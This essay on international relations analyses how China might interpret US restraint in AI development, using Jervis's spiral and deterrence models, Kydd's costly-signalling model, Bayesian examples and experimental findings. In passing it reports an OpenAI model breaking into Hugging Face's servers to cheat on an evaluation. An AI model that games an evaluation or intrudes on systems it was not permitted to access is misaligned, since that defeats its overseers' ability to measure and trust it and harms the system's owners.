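# How Rivals Interpret Restraint by the Leading AI Power: Weakness, Goodwill or Locking In a Lead

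## What a leader's restraint is, and why its interpretation matters

In the politics of technology, restraint means forgoing or delaying a step one could take to advance a technology, or proposing that all sides forgo it. In artificial intelligence (AI), a laboratory may put off training a larger model, a government may tell its companies to wait, or either may appeal to everyone to slow down. Restraint matters most when it comes from the leader, or frontrunner, meaning the state (or its companies taken together) with the most capable AI systems. In late 2026 the leader is the United States, and the main rival that has to interpret its actions is China.

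Officials in the rival state can see a slowdown but not the motive behind it, and their response depends on the motive they infer. The same pause can lead them to join in, wait, or speed up. The problem became practical in 2026, when employees of US laboratories petitioned in July for a slower pace and the heads of US laboratories called in September for a slowdown.

Suppose the United States announced that its laboratories would not train a stronger model for a year, and invited China to do the same. An official in Beijing might interpret this as weakness and conclude that the United States could not or dared not go on. Perhaps the laboratories were short of electricity and were using safety as an excuse. A rival who believed that would see the year as a chance to overtake.

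The goodwill reading is that the leader fears the danger or wants to cooperate, and would keep to a fair agreement. Here the official might have the July petition in mind. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed it after an OpenAI model hacked into the Hugging Face platform's servers to cheat on an evaluation. They asked the US government to help "pace" the industry, the 2026 term for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Having just learned of such a break-in, the signers could easily have wanted a slowdown for the reason they gave.

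On the lock-in reading, the leader wants to preserve its current lead. The official notices that US companies will have the best models and the most computing power when the pause begins, and that they will still have both when it ends if China accepts.

These beliefs can be true at the same time. The head of a laboratory may fear the technology and also be glad to stay in front. A rival's interpretation also doesn't determine its response alone. A rival that thinks the leader is stuck may race to pass it, or may relax because nobody is pulling away.

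### Forms of restraint

The form of restraint matters because it determines what the leader gives up. A freeze proposal is an offer for all sides to stop or slow down together from their current positions. The leader gives up nothing until the others accept, and if they do, it stays ahead. In a unilateral slowdown, the leader slows down whether or not others do, so it gives up some of its lead with no promise of anything in return.

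Withholding a product is a narrower form of restraint. The laboratory finishes a system but does not sell or publish it, or sells it only to a few customers. The laboratory's abilities have still grown, but the public and the rival cannot use the model, and the rival knows less about how far ahead the leader is.

A ceiling sets the same absolute limit for every state, for instance on the computing power used in a single training run. People easily confuse it with a freeze, which keeps the lagging state behind. A ceiling at or above the leader's present level allows the lagging state to keep advancing until it reaches the limit, so the gap can close.

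### Jervis's two models

Political scientists studied this problem long before AI. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis compared two models of how states come into conflict. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching note on the relevant chapter, explains that in both models a state adopts a policy expecting it to improve the other side's behaviour, but the policy makes that behaviour worse. The models differ on which policy has this effect.

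In the spiral model, firmness causes the damage. Two states have only minor differences, and the rival wants little more than security. One state threatens the other, expecting it to back down, but the other is frightened or offended and becomes more belligerent. The first state decides that its threat was too mild and issues a harsher one. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, psychology helps to keep this going because leaders underrate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows they had no choice. They therefore mistake a frightened reaction for unprovoked malice.

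In the deterrence model, concessions are harmful because the rival wants more than it has so far admitted. It believes that its pressure produced the concession, expects more pressure to produce more, and raises its demands. When the conceding state finally draws a line, the rival does not believe the warning and crosses it. This model therefore involves two errors, compared with one in the spiral model. The conceding state misjudges the effect of its concession, and the rival then misjudges the conceding state's resolve. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* describes the core of the theory as the danger that an aggressor will think the status quo powers weak "in capability or resolve". A rival that interprets an AI leader's restraint as weakness may likewise believe that the leader is unable to go on or that it is afraid to.

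The world wars are the standard examples of the spiral and deterrence models. According to notes at adambrown.info on Jervis's essay "War and Misperception", the spiral model fits the First World War, in which states exaggerated one another's hostility, and the deterrence model fits the Second, in which aggressors underestimated others' willingness to fight.

Applied to AI, the models imply opposite policies. If China builds fast mainly because it fears American dominance, every American acceleration increases that fear, and restraint is the way to reduce it. If China wants supremacy, its leaders will read restraint as a sign that the United States is weakening, and they will press harder. A US government that does not know which motive drives China must still choose between these policies, and the wrong choice will make the situation worse.

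MIT OpenCourseWare gives some tests for telling the cases apart. A state that knows it is the aggressor will infer weakness from almost any concession. A strong state is riskier to appease than a weak one, because it more readily credits its own threats for the concession. Concessions are also riskier when each gain makes the next one easier to take. The last two tests count against American restraint, because China is strong and better models help to build the next ones. But the most important test is what the rival wants, which is itself in dispute. MIT OpenCourseWare also notes that both policies would work in some cases and neither would in others.

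In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis observes that without a sovereign above them, even states satisfied with the status quo find it hard to reach goals they share. Peaceful aims on both sides are therefore not enough for a joint slowdown. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera criticizes Jervis for not spelling out the elements of a spiral. He distinguishes three types with different causes and solutions, so a gesture that calms one type may do nothing for another.

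The lock-in reading fits neither model well. In both models, the rival agrees that the other side has conceded something, but a rival who suspects lock-in denies this. It sees a freeze proposal as a demand presented as an offer, so a leader who follows the spiral model's advice and makes a conciliatory gesture may find that the rival takes it as coercion.

### How large the American lead is

Nobody seriously disputes that US companies are ahead, but people disagree about how far. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese models has "effectively closed". It bases this on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between models. In March 2026 the best US model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7%.

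That percentage means very little because Arena's scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing either model. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point gap implies that voters would prefer the US model about 56% of the time. That is a small edge, and it reflects what voters like rather than the most a model can do. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

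The lead looks larger when measured in time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI gave each model an estimated ability score based on which tasks it solved. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly twelve times those of DeepSeek's model.

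DeepSeek's own results put the same model level with US systems that were only two months old. The choice of test explains much of the difference. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but they scored 44% and 78% on an unpublished programming test. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, and an easy test hides differences between the strongest models. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China's, but it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results. The research group Epoch AI reaches a figure similar to CAISI's with its own index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

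A newer estimate of the lag is much shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The count was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days on 3 December, and it will keep rising until somebody releases a better open model. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a leader that withholds products will look closer to its rivals than it is.

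The gap also varies by field. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that an earlier Kimi model scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

Chinese officials' beliefs about the AI gap with the US may matter more than its true size, and the estimates they see in print are low. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of around 3% and calls it the lowest on record, although it also cites Stanford's lower figure of 2.7% from March. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts China's lag at two to three months.

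How restraint looks to rivals depends on the size of the lead. A leader three months ahead soon risks losing first place if it slows down unilaterally, so rivals can't easily dismiss the slowdown as a manoeuvre and may take it for a sign of trouble at home. A leader further ahead can pause with little risk, so its pause reveals little about its motive. A longer lead also gives the leader more to lock in with a freeze, but a leader whose rival is closing fast has a more urgent reason to propose one. By Raschka's scores, a freeze on 3 December would have held Anthropic's model, the best in the US, at 368 points and Moonshot's Kimi at 337. A ceiling at 368, by contrast, would have let Moonshot gain 31 points and draw level while Anthropic stood still.

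Chinese officials also judge restraint against what the United States already does to stay ahead. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that Chinese researchers have "far less computing power" because of export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He wants Washington to refuse any bargain that trades looser controls for Chinese safety measures. A US offer to slow down together therefore comes from a government that is already slowing China unilaterally.

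Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers it as one way for companies with little computing power to keep up. Anthropic had by then spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation makes a company's motive for withholding a product harder to interpret, because rivals cannot distil a model that nobody outside the company can query. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other pressures, could increase the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

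*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose trained weights, the numbers that make the model work, "are released for anyone to download and run". Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Once the weights are public, no later agreement can recall them.

### Plans that begin at home

Under some plans to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, a state first binds its own laboratories by law and then seeks a treaty with other states. Between the law and the treaty, the leader slows down alone, and its rival must decide how to respond based on how it interprets that restraint. If the rival speeds up, it could catch up in about three months by Raschka's estimate or about eight by CAISI's, assuming it can keep its pace without new American models to learn from. Opponents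 of the law would then have their best argument for repeal, and a rival that foresees repeal has less reason to join the treaty.

Under Sheehan's less demanding proposal, both countries would keep advancing AI, and each would reduce the risks out of self-interest. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and he does not ask either government to trust the other. But he wants regular talks, because leaders with no information about the other side's safeguards will "assume the worst". A national halt requires more than parallel safety work does, because the rival has to believe that the leading country has stopped, will stay stopped, and did not stop merely to keep its lead.

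## How an act of restraint changes a rival's beliefs

Officials in Beijing cannot see American motives, but they can ask which motives would have led to the act they saw. If a leader bent on dominance and a leader afraid of the technology would have made the same offer, officials cannot use the offer to tell which one they face. They learn far more from an act that a leader bent on dominance would almost never choose. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. It reveals motive because a leader with other motives would lose too much by copying it.

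Much of the theory of such signals comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argues that states can reassure each other, contrary to many scholars' view that mistrust prevents cooperation. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure others if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd developed the theory further in a book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

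### Kydd's model of reassurance

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes give a compact version of the model with numbers. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each is either benign or hostile, and knows its own type but not the other's. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it defects while the other cooperates, 0 if both defect, and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. A hostile state's payoffs are the same, except that it gets 2 for defecting while the other cooperates and 1 for mutual cooperation. It therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, while a benign state prefers to cooperate if it can count on the other to do the same.

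Kydd defines trust as the probability t that the other state is benign. Suppose the two states meet only once. A benign state that cooperates gets 2 with probability t and −1 otherwise, which averages 3t − 1. If it defects, it averages t. Cooperating is better only when t is above one half. Two benign states that each put t at one third will both defect and get nothing, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. This is the security dilemma, in which states with no real quarrel end up in conflict because they cannot be sure of each other.

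Kydd's solution is to let the states meet twice, with different stakes the first time. His model multiplies all first-round payoffs by α, so α = 0.5 means the first meeting matters half as much as the second. A hostile state that cooperates in the first round always loses exactly α, but it gains a chance to cheat a trusting partner in the second, which is worth 2t on average. It will therefore refuse to pretend to be friendly once α is above 2t.

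A benign state gains the same 2t from being trusted, because trust makes mutual cooperation possible in the second round. But it loses less in the first round. If it cooperates, it loses α when the partner is hostile and gains an extra α when the partner is benign, so for t below one half its expected loss is α(1 − 2t). It will therefore cooperate as long as α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t). When α is between these two limits, benign states cooperate and hostile ones do not, so a single cooperative act shows that a state is benign.

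With t at one third, the limits are 0.67 and 2. Below 0.67, a hostile state will sometimes bluff, and above 2, no state will risk cooperating. When trust is already high and the first-round stakes are low, even hostile states cooperate in the first round, so their rivals learn nothing from it.

Kydd's most optimistic claim is that benign states can find a suitable signal "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This is mathematically correct, since the upper limit on the signal's size is always above the lower one. However, the suitable range is only 0.20 to 0.25 at t = 0.1, and 0.040 to 0.042 at t = 0.02. Deeply mistrustful states would have to choose the size of their first step more precisely than any government can.

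Kydd's main opponents are the offensive realists, who hold that a state can never be confident of another's intentions and must plan for the worst. They describe a "Goldilocks problem" in which a cooperative act is either so safe that a hostile state would copy it or so dangerous that a benign one would not risk it. Kydd showed that some act between these extremes always exists, at least for perfectly rational states. Acharya and Ramsay, in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reached a more pessimistic result with a model in which even minor misperceptions stop states from cooperating. Yoder and Haynes reply that the states in that model can only talk, so the result doesn't apply to an argument about risky acts.

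### How much a leader has to give up

The same logic applies to a leader in AI. An act of restraint distinguishes a cautious leader from an advantage-seeking one if the cautious leader would lose no more by it than it would gain from being trusted, and the advantage-seeking leader would lose more. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose the lead is worth 3 to a cautious leader, which weighs the danger of continuing against the advantage, and 10 to an advantage-seeker. Being trusted is worth 6 to either, because a rival that trusts the leader will also slow down and drop some of its hostile measures. If the leader gives up a share s of its lead, the cautious one loses 3s and the advantage-seeker loses 10s. Giving up any share to gain trust is worthwhile for the cautious leader, since it loses at most 3 and gains 6. It isn't worthwhile for the advantage-seeker once 10s is more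 than 6, so the rival can use this act to tell the two apart only if s is above 0.6.

A freeze proposal gives up none of the lead, so s = 0. Because both types gain from making the offer, both will make it.

If the rival keeps advancing at its usual pace and every month of lead is worth the same, a leader that stands still loses a month of lead for each month of pause. Giving up more than 0.6 of its lead would take a pause of almost five months on CAISI's estimate of an eight-month American lead, or eight weeks on Raschka's count of 93 days. A two-week pause would fall far short on either estimate, however sincerely the leader announced it.

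The condition also depends on what the rival offers in return, because a larger reward gives an advantage-seeker more reason to show restraint too. If being trusted were worth 9, the leader would have to give up more than 0.9 of its lead to prove anything. If it were worth more than 10, an advantage-seeker would give up its entire lead to be trusted, and no act could separate the types. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) describes this problem in general form. A state that offers large rewards for cooperation gets more of it in the short run, but much of it comes from hostile states that want the reward.

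If the rival hedges instead, being trusted is worth only 3 and the threshold falls to 0.3. Yoder (2019) found in *Hedging for Better Bets* that a declining state can make a rising state's cooperation more believable through limited containment, because a hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly. Schram and Yoder likewise found in *Putting Yourself Out There* that war becomes avoidable when the declining state can respond in limited ways, and that the rising state can then show its preferences by holding back. In both models the rising state is the one that has to reassure, but the point about rewards also applies to a leader in AI. If China kept building its own chips during an American pause, Americans might take that as a rebuff, but it would make the pause better evidence of American motives.

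Talk alone can sometimes inform a rival. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* models three types of state. The normal type arms only if it is almost sure the other will, the very tough type has a high propensity to arm, and the fairly tough type wants to do whatever its opponent does. Messages can carry information because the fairly tough type cares most about finding out what its opponent will do, and so chooses what to say for different reasons than the other two. But the normal and very tough types both mainly want the opponent not to arm. A rival could therefore learn something from a freeze proposal without learning what it most wants to know, which is whether the leader is harmless or dangerous.

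### Leaders that slow down because they must

The two kinds of leader described so far don't account for the weakness reading. A third kind, the constrained leader, slows down because it lacks the electricity, money or nerve to go on. It would have lost the lead anyway, so it sacrifices nothing by giving it up, and it passes Kydd's test for a reason unrelated to goodwill. Giving up a lead can therefore convince a rival that the leader is not an advantage-seeker, yet leave the rival unsure whether the leader has goodwill or is constrained.

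Bayes' rule gives the rival's new beliefs about all three types. The rival starts with a prior, which is its belief about the leader before the act. For each type, it multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the chance that a leader of that type would act this way. It then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the new beliefs add up to one. Suppose the rival starts with priors of 0.2 for cautious, 0.6 for advantage-seeking and 0.2 for constrained.

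| Act | Chance that a cautious / advantage-seeking / constrained leader would do it | Rival's belief afterwards, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze proposal | 0.80 / 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Unilateral slowdown | 0.40 / 0.05 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.13 / 0.52 |
| Slowdown with visible capacity to resume | 0.30 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.73 / 0.22 / 0.05 |

The freeze proposal doesn't change the rival's beliefs, because every type of leader is equally likely to make it. The rival still puts the probability of lock-in at 0.6, which is a fair reading of the proposal.

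For the unilateral slowdown, the three products are 0.08, 0.03 and 0.12, which sum to 0.23. Dividing each product by that sum lowers the probability the rival gives to the lock-in reading from 0.60 to 0.13. But the probability it gives to the leader being constrained rises from 0.20 to 0.52, because a constrained leader is the most likely of the three types to slow down. A rival that now thinks the leader is weak may decide to overtake it.

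To avoid this, the leader has to show that it could go on. It might keep its data centres powered and its research staff in place, and let outsiders see that the chips for the next training run are idle. A constrained leader can't put on that display, so the likelihood of seeing it from one drops to 0.02. The rival's belief that the leader is cautious then reaches 0.73. Its belief in the lock-in reading ends at 0.22, compared with 0.13 after the plain slowdown, even though an advantage-seeker is less likely to put on this display. This is because the rival has nearly ruled out a constrained leader, so the probability it had given that explanation shifts to the other two.

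With the payoffs in Kydd's model, a benign state should cooperate once it thinks the other state is more than 50% likely to be benign. If China applied the same threshold to the chance that the leader is cautious, only the last of the three acts would raise its estimate far enough.

A hostile rival might start with probabilities of 0.02 for cautious, 0.90 for advantage-seeking and 0.08 for constrained. The best act in the table then raises cautious only to 0.17 and leaves advantage-seeking at 0.78. The evidence is as strong as before, because the act still multiplies the odds of cautious against advantage-seeking by ten, but the first rival started at odds of one to three and this one at one to 45. If the leader then performs a second, independent act of the same strength, the probability of cautious rises to 0.68.

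Two costly acts can thus convince a rival of goodwill when one cannot, even if the rival began almost certain of bad faith. If the leader gives up after one unrewarded gesture, the rival's belief in its goodwill will have risen more than eightfold, but only to 0.17, and the leader's own hawks will wrongly say that the rival ignores evidence.

A leader's failure to show restraint also changes a rival's beliefs, but by less. If the leader in the first example could have slowed down unilaterally but carried on, the rival's belief that it is cautious falls only from 0.20 to 0.16, because leaders of every kind except the constrained would often carry on.

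### How people play the game

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round game on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. They repeatedly paired players at random and paid them according to the outcome. Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to double them. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type, with 50 cents for a correct guess, and said how confident they were.

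As Kydd expected, a cooperative signal was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Players also raised their trust more when the signal came at higher stakes. In the second round, pairs of benign players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

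Benign pairs still cooperated much less often than perfectly rational ones would have. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, perfectly rational benign pairs would always have cooperated in the second round. Real pairs did so just over 40% of the time at the best level of stakes, and 54% of the time under the best conditions, which included high initial trust. When initial trust was low, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. This goes against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust is no obstacle.

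Many players were too pessimistic. In conditions where a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, 43.4% of choices were defections. In one such condition, cooperating earned $0.91 on average and defecting earned $0.65. The players who wrongly defected also learned less from what they saw. After a partner cooperated, they raised their trust by 0.19, compared with 0.25 for players who had cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%.

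The players were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes grant that officials might behave more rationally. But they designed the experiment as an easy test, in which the players knew the exact payoffs and odds. No official knows either about a foreign government. The 0.73 and 0.68 in the Bayesian example therefore seem to be upper limits on how far a real rival's beliefs would move, even before accounting for the biases psychologists have found in how people read their adversaries.

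### Costs that a rival cannot see

The example assumes that the rival knows how much the leader gave up by slowing down. This is hard to know in AI, because a laboratory can announce a pause and keep training a model in private without the public seeing any difference. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applies signalling theory to AI developers, treats this as a problem of "fakeability", or how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it stands for. It also covers how a signal's meaning shifts over time. Once companies learn that pauses win trust, some will pause just to appear trustworthy.

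If a rival can't tell a real slowdown from a sham, a leader that makes a real sacrifice can end up looking worse. Suppose an advantage-seeker has a further 0.3 chance of staging a convincing sham. The likelihood of seeing an apparent slowdown from an advantage-seeker then rises from 0.03 to 0.33. Starting from the milder priors, the rival's belief that the leader is being cautious rises only from 0.20 to 0.23, while its belief that the leader is locking in a lead rises from 0.60 to 0.76.

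Even when a slowdown is honest, outsiders find it hard to estimate how much the leader gives up. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, modelled a receiver unsure of both the sender's goals and its time horizon, meaning how far ahead the sender looks. A government that thinks in decades may see a six-month pause as a minor loss if it expects to regain the lead, but the same pause could ruin a company that has to raise money next quarter. Chinese officials who don't know which outlook lies behind an American slowdown cannot tell how much it proves about American goals.

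Monitoring would help more if both sides saw the same results. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, found that when states see each other's actions imperfectly, public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation but private ones lead to conflict. If Chinese intelligence wrongly concludes that an American laboratory has resumed training and keeps this to itself, the Americans will not understand why China has sped up. With a shared monitoring record, they would at least know which activity they had to explain.

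### Two acts that are really one

The jump from 0.17 to 0.68 depended on the second act being independent of the first, which often won't be true. If American laboratories pause in March and the government endorses the pause in April, both acts may come from the same decision. If they do, the rival has seen only one act of restraint, and its belief in caution stays at 0.17.

Partly connected acts have an intermediate effect. Suppose that, after slowing down once, a cautious leader has a 0.9 chance of taking the second step, and the other two types have a 0.5 chance. The second act then raises the rival's belief that the leader is cautious from 0.17 to only 0.27. Two acts are independent only if an advantage-seeker would have separate reasons to avoid each. For instance, slowing a training run reduces a leader's technical lead, while relaxing export controls gives the rival chips. A leader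 that had accepted the first loss would still have strong reasons to resist the second.

### Capacity as a threat

In the example, the leader's visible capacity to resume did the most to keep it from looking weak, but a rival may see that capacity quite differently. An advantage-seeker would also want to keep its chips and staff ready during a pause. It gives up less by pausing if it can start again whenever it wants. If this raises the likelihood of an advantage-seeker pausing in this way from 0.03 to 0.20, the rival's belief in caution after the act falls from 0.73 to 0.33, and its belief in lock-in returns to 0.65.

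The leader's capacity to resume also makes misplaced trust more dangerous for the rival. Even at a probability of 0.73 for caution, the rival sees a chance of more than one in five that the leader is an advantage-seeker, which could resume at full strength after the rival had relaxed. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that the main military gestures of reassurance, such as cutting forces or forgoing offensive weapons, all reduce the sender's ability to attack or coerce. A leader that keeps the capacity to resume retains that ability.

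The leader wants to reassure its rival and show resolve at the same time, which is difficult. Yoder separates reassurance, in which a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with the other side's, from coercive bargaining, in which it tries to show that they are incompatible and that it is resolved to fight for them. Reassurance counters the belief that the leader's restraint is meant to lock in its lead, while showing resolve counters the belief that it is a sign of weakness. Yoder accepts that some cases call for both, such as when a threat has to come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. The sender then has to look neither too mild nor too hostile, which is much harder to convey than either extreme.

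He also argues that reassurance is generally the harder of the two. A state that wants to look resolved can make a public threat and let its own citizens punish it if it backs down. An honest state loses nothing by doing this, because it never meant to back down. A state promising restraint is much less able to send such a signal, because its public is often hawkish and may not mind when a leader breaks a promise to a rival. Experiments have found that citizens punish broken assurances less than dropped threats, or not at all. An American president who vowed to keep the laboratories paused would therefore risk little by breaking the vow. That leaves acts that require even an honest leader to give something up at the start, and honest leaders are understandably slow to choose them.

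Yoder's point about arms control is also a problem for freeze proposals. Signing an agreement shows a state's good intentions only if the agreement favours its rival, because a state that wanted to exploit its rival would also sign one that favoured itself. The leading power therefore cannot show good intentions by agreeing to a freeze that preserves its lead, though it might by agreeing to a ceiling that lets the rival catch up.

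### Motives that change later

What a rival learns about today's leader may not apply to next year's. In the example, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the American leadership changes during the pause, and that the rival knows nothing about the successor, so it falls back on its original prior of 0.2 for caution. The chance that a cautious leader will be in charge at the end of the pause is then 0.57 rather than 0.73. Frequent elections, or a laboratory board that may replace its chief executive, could lower that chance further.

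Leaders may also change their conduct as they gain power, even if their motives stay the same. According to Yoder, a rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its aims, because bad behaviour would provoke the stronger state into stopping its rise. Its cooperation during that period therefore predicts little about how it will act once it is strong. In his example, China did little to challenge the American-led order in the early 2000s, but observers in Washington knew that even a China with hostile aims would have had reason to be patient.

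It isn't clear which state this describes in AI. If the American lead is shrinking, the United States is the declining power. Yoder argues that other states worry less about a declining state's future intentions because they will become less vulnerable to it, and that its conduct at the height of its power has probably already revealed its preferences. On this view, Chinese officials who expect to catch up would care less about why the United States slowed down, and might judge it by the export controls it imposed when it was further ahead.

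But if better models help build the next ones, the American lead could widen, making the United States the rising power as well as the leading one. It would then be showing restraint while China can still respond effectively. If China expected to lose that ability, it would have reason to discount American good behaviour, just as Americans discounted China's. How much a slowdown reassures a rival therefore depends on what the rival expects of the technology, even when both sides agree about the present gap.

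### The problem of several issues

Kydd sometimes writes as if a state had one general disposition, so that cooperation over trade could reassure a partner about security. Yoder objects that states may agree on one issue and clash on another. His example is the South China Sea, where China might be seeking natural resources, military advantage, control over shipping or satisfaction of a national claim. The United States has little reason to fear some of these and strong reason to fear others, so China has an interest in saying its aims are the harmless ones.

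An American slowdown might show Beijing that the laboratories are afraid of losing control of their models. It would not show that the US government had stopped trying to keep China behind in chips or military technology, which may be what Beijing cares about most. Beijing could then be right to interpret the slowdown as goodwill on AI accidents and as an attempt to lock in a lead on nearly everything else.

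### When neither side knows what the other would welcome

Most of these models assume that everyone agrees on what counts as cooperation. Haynes and Yoder drop this assumption in *Offsetting Uncertainty* and get a more hopeful result. On many real issues, whether an act is cooperative depends on what the receiver wants. A sender may not know what that is, and then it has no reason to fake cooperation because it can't tell which acts the receiver would see as cooperative.

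Suppose a state must choose between two policies. It prefers the first by a margin of 2, and being trusted is worth 3 to it. If it knows that the other side likes the second policy, it gains 1 by pretending to like it too. If it thinks the other side is equally likely to favour either, switching loses it 2 and doesn't improve its chances of being trusted. It then has no reason to pretend, so its choice reveals its goals. Haynes and Yoder illustrate this logic with the split between China and the Soviet Union, and draw implications for US-China relations today.

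In AI, a leader is only sometimes unsure what its rival wants. An American laboratory may have no idea whether Beijing would welcome a pause, resent it as pressure or see it as irrelevant, and if it pauses anyway, that is fairly good evidence of its own views. But when a rival has said plainly what it wants, such as access to advanced chips, the leader knows exactly how to feign goodwill and has an incentive to do so.

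In *Mutual Uncertainty and Credible Communication*, Yoder and Haynes tested the idea in a laboratory and found that senders signaled more honestly when neither side knew the other's preferences. Receivers' beliefs about the senders became more accurate, but the receivers became no more confident in those beliefs because they didn't notice that the signals had improved. A rival might likewise judge an American slowdown correctly but not trust that judgment enough to slow down itself.

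### Restraint as a test of the rival

A slowdown also gives the leader a chance to learn about the rival. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, studied declining states that withdraw from a region. Withdrawal removes a constraint on the rising state, which makes a hostile one more likely to try to overturn the regional order. Good behaviour after a withdrawal is therefore better evidence of benign aims than good behaviour under pressure. Yoder found that the withdrawing state learns most when it pulls back early, from a position of strength.

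Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* examines four historical cases, including Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere as the United States rose. The cases largely fit his theory, but the leaders seem to have been mostly unaware that they could learn about the rising state by withdrawing or putting up limited opposition.

This test of a rival's motives is less reliable in AI. A state that invades its neighbours after a withdrawal has shown what it wanted. If China kept training larger models during an American pause, it might be acting out of ambition or fear. Both motives lead to the same behaviour until China draws level, and by then the United States has lost the lead that made the test safe.

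## When restraint is read as weakness

Chinese officials who see an American slowdown as weakness will assume that the United States slowed down because it lacked money, electricity, nerve or public support. They then expect it to make further concessions for the same reason, perhaps on chips or Taiwan, and they act on that expectation.

How rivals respond to apparent weakness depends on how long they think the leader's trouble will last. An American power shortage that will end in a year gives them good reason to hurry. If the American public has turned against AI for good, China can wait, since the next concession should come without any pressure.

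The weakest step in this chain is from a specific weakness to an expectation that Washington will back down on other issues. Officials may correctly see that the laboratories are short of electricity and still not expect this, because a power shortage has little bearing on whether the United States would defend Taiwan.

### Telling inability from choice

A company that stops dangerous research because of a shortage usually behaves differently from one that stops by choice. If it has run out of money, it also cuts sales staff and old products, and it pays more to borrow. If it is short of electricity, it keeps bidding for more. A company that has chosen to stop leaves power it has already paid for unused and continues work it considers safe. Foreign officials can see some of these signs in company accounts, chip orders and job advertisements.

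Restraint is also harder to read as weakness when it comes after a model has been built. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by shutting down the more capable of the two models involved, an unreleased prototype, and cutting off its own researchers' access to it. OpenAI had already built this model, and it worked alarmingly well, so a lack of money or chips is a poor explanation for shelving it. However, outsiders have only the company's word for the shutdown.

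Rivals may read a slowdown differently depending on whether a leader imposes it over domestic opposition or yields to domestic pressure. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders' choices at home may shape their reputation abroad as much as their foreign policy does. Soviet officials, for example, were reportedly impressed when Ronald Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981. By the same logic, a president who forced unwilling AI companies to slow down might look stronger, while one who gave in to angry voters might look weaker.

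Lack of nerve is the hardest to identify, because a government that fears the technology and a government that has lost its nerve would both pause training. The first should still hold firm on export controls or Taiwan, while the second should give way there too. A rival that has seen only the pause must guess whether a government's conduct on one issue predicts its conduct on another, which political scientists have argued about for decades.

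### What rivals concluded when a state backed down

In this debate, resolve means a state's willingness to risk war for its aims. Cold War deterrence theorists, above all Thomas Schelling, held that a state that backed down in Asia would lose its reputation for resolve in Europe too. The United States fought in distant countries partly for this reason.

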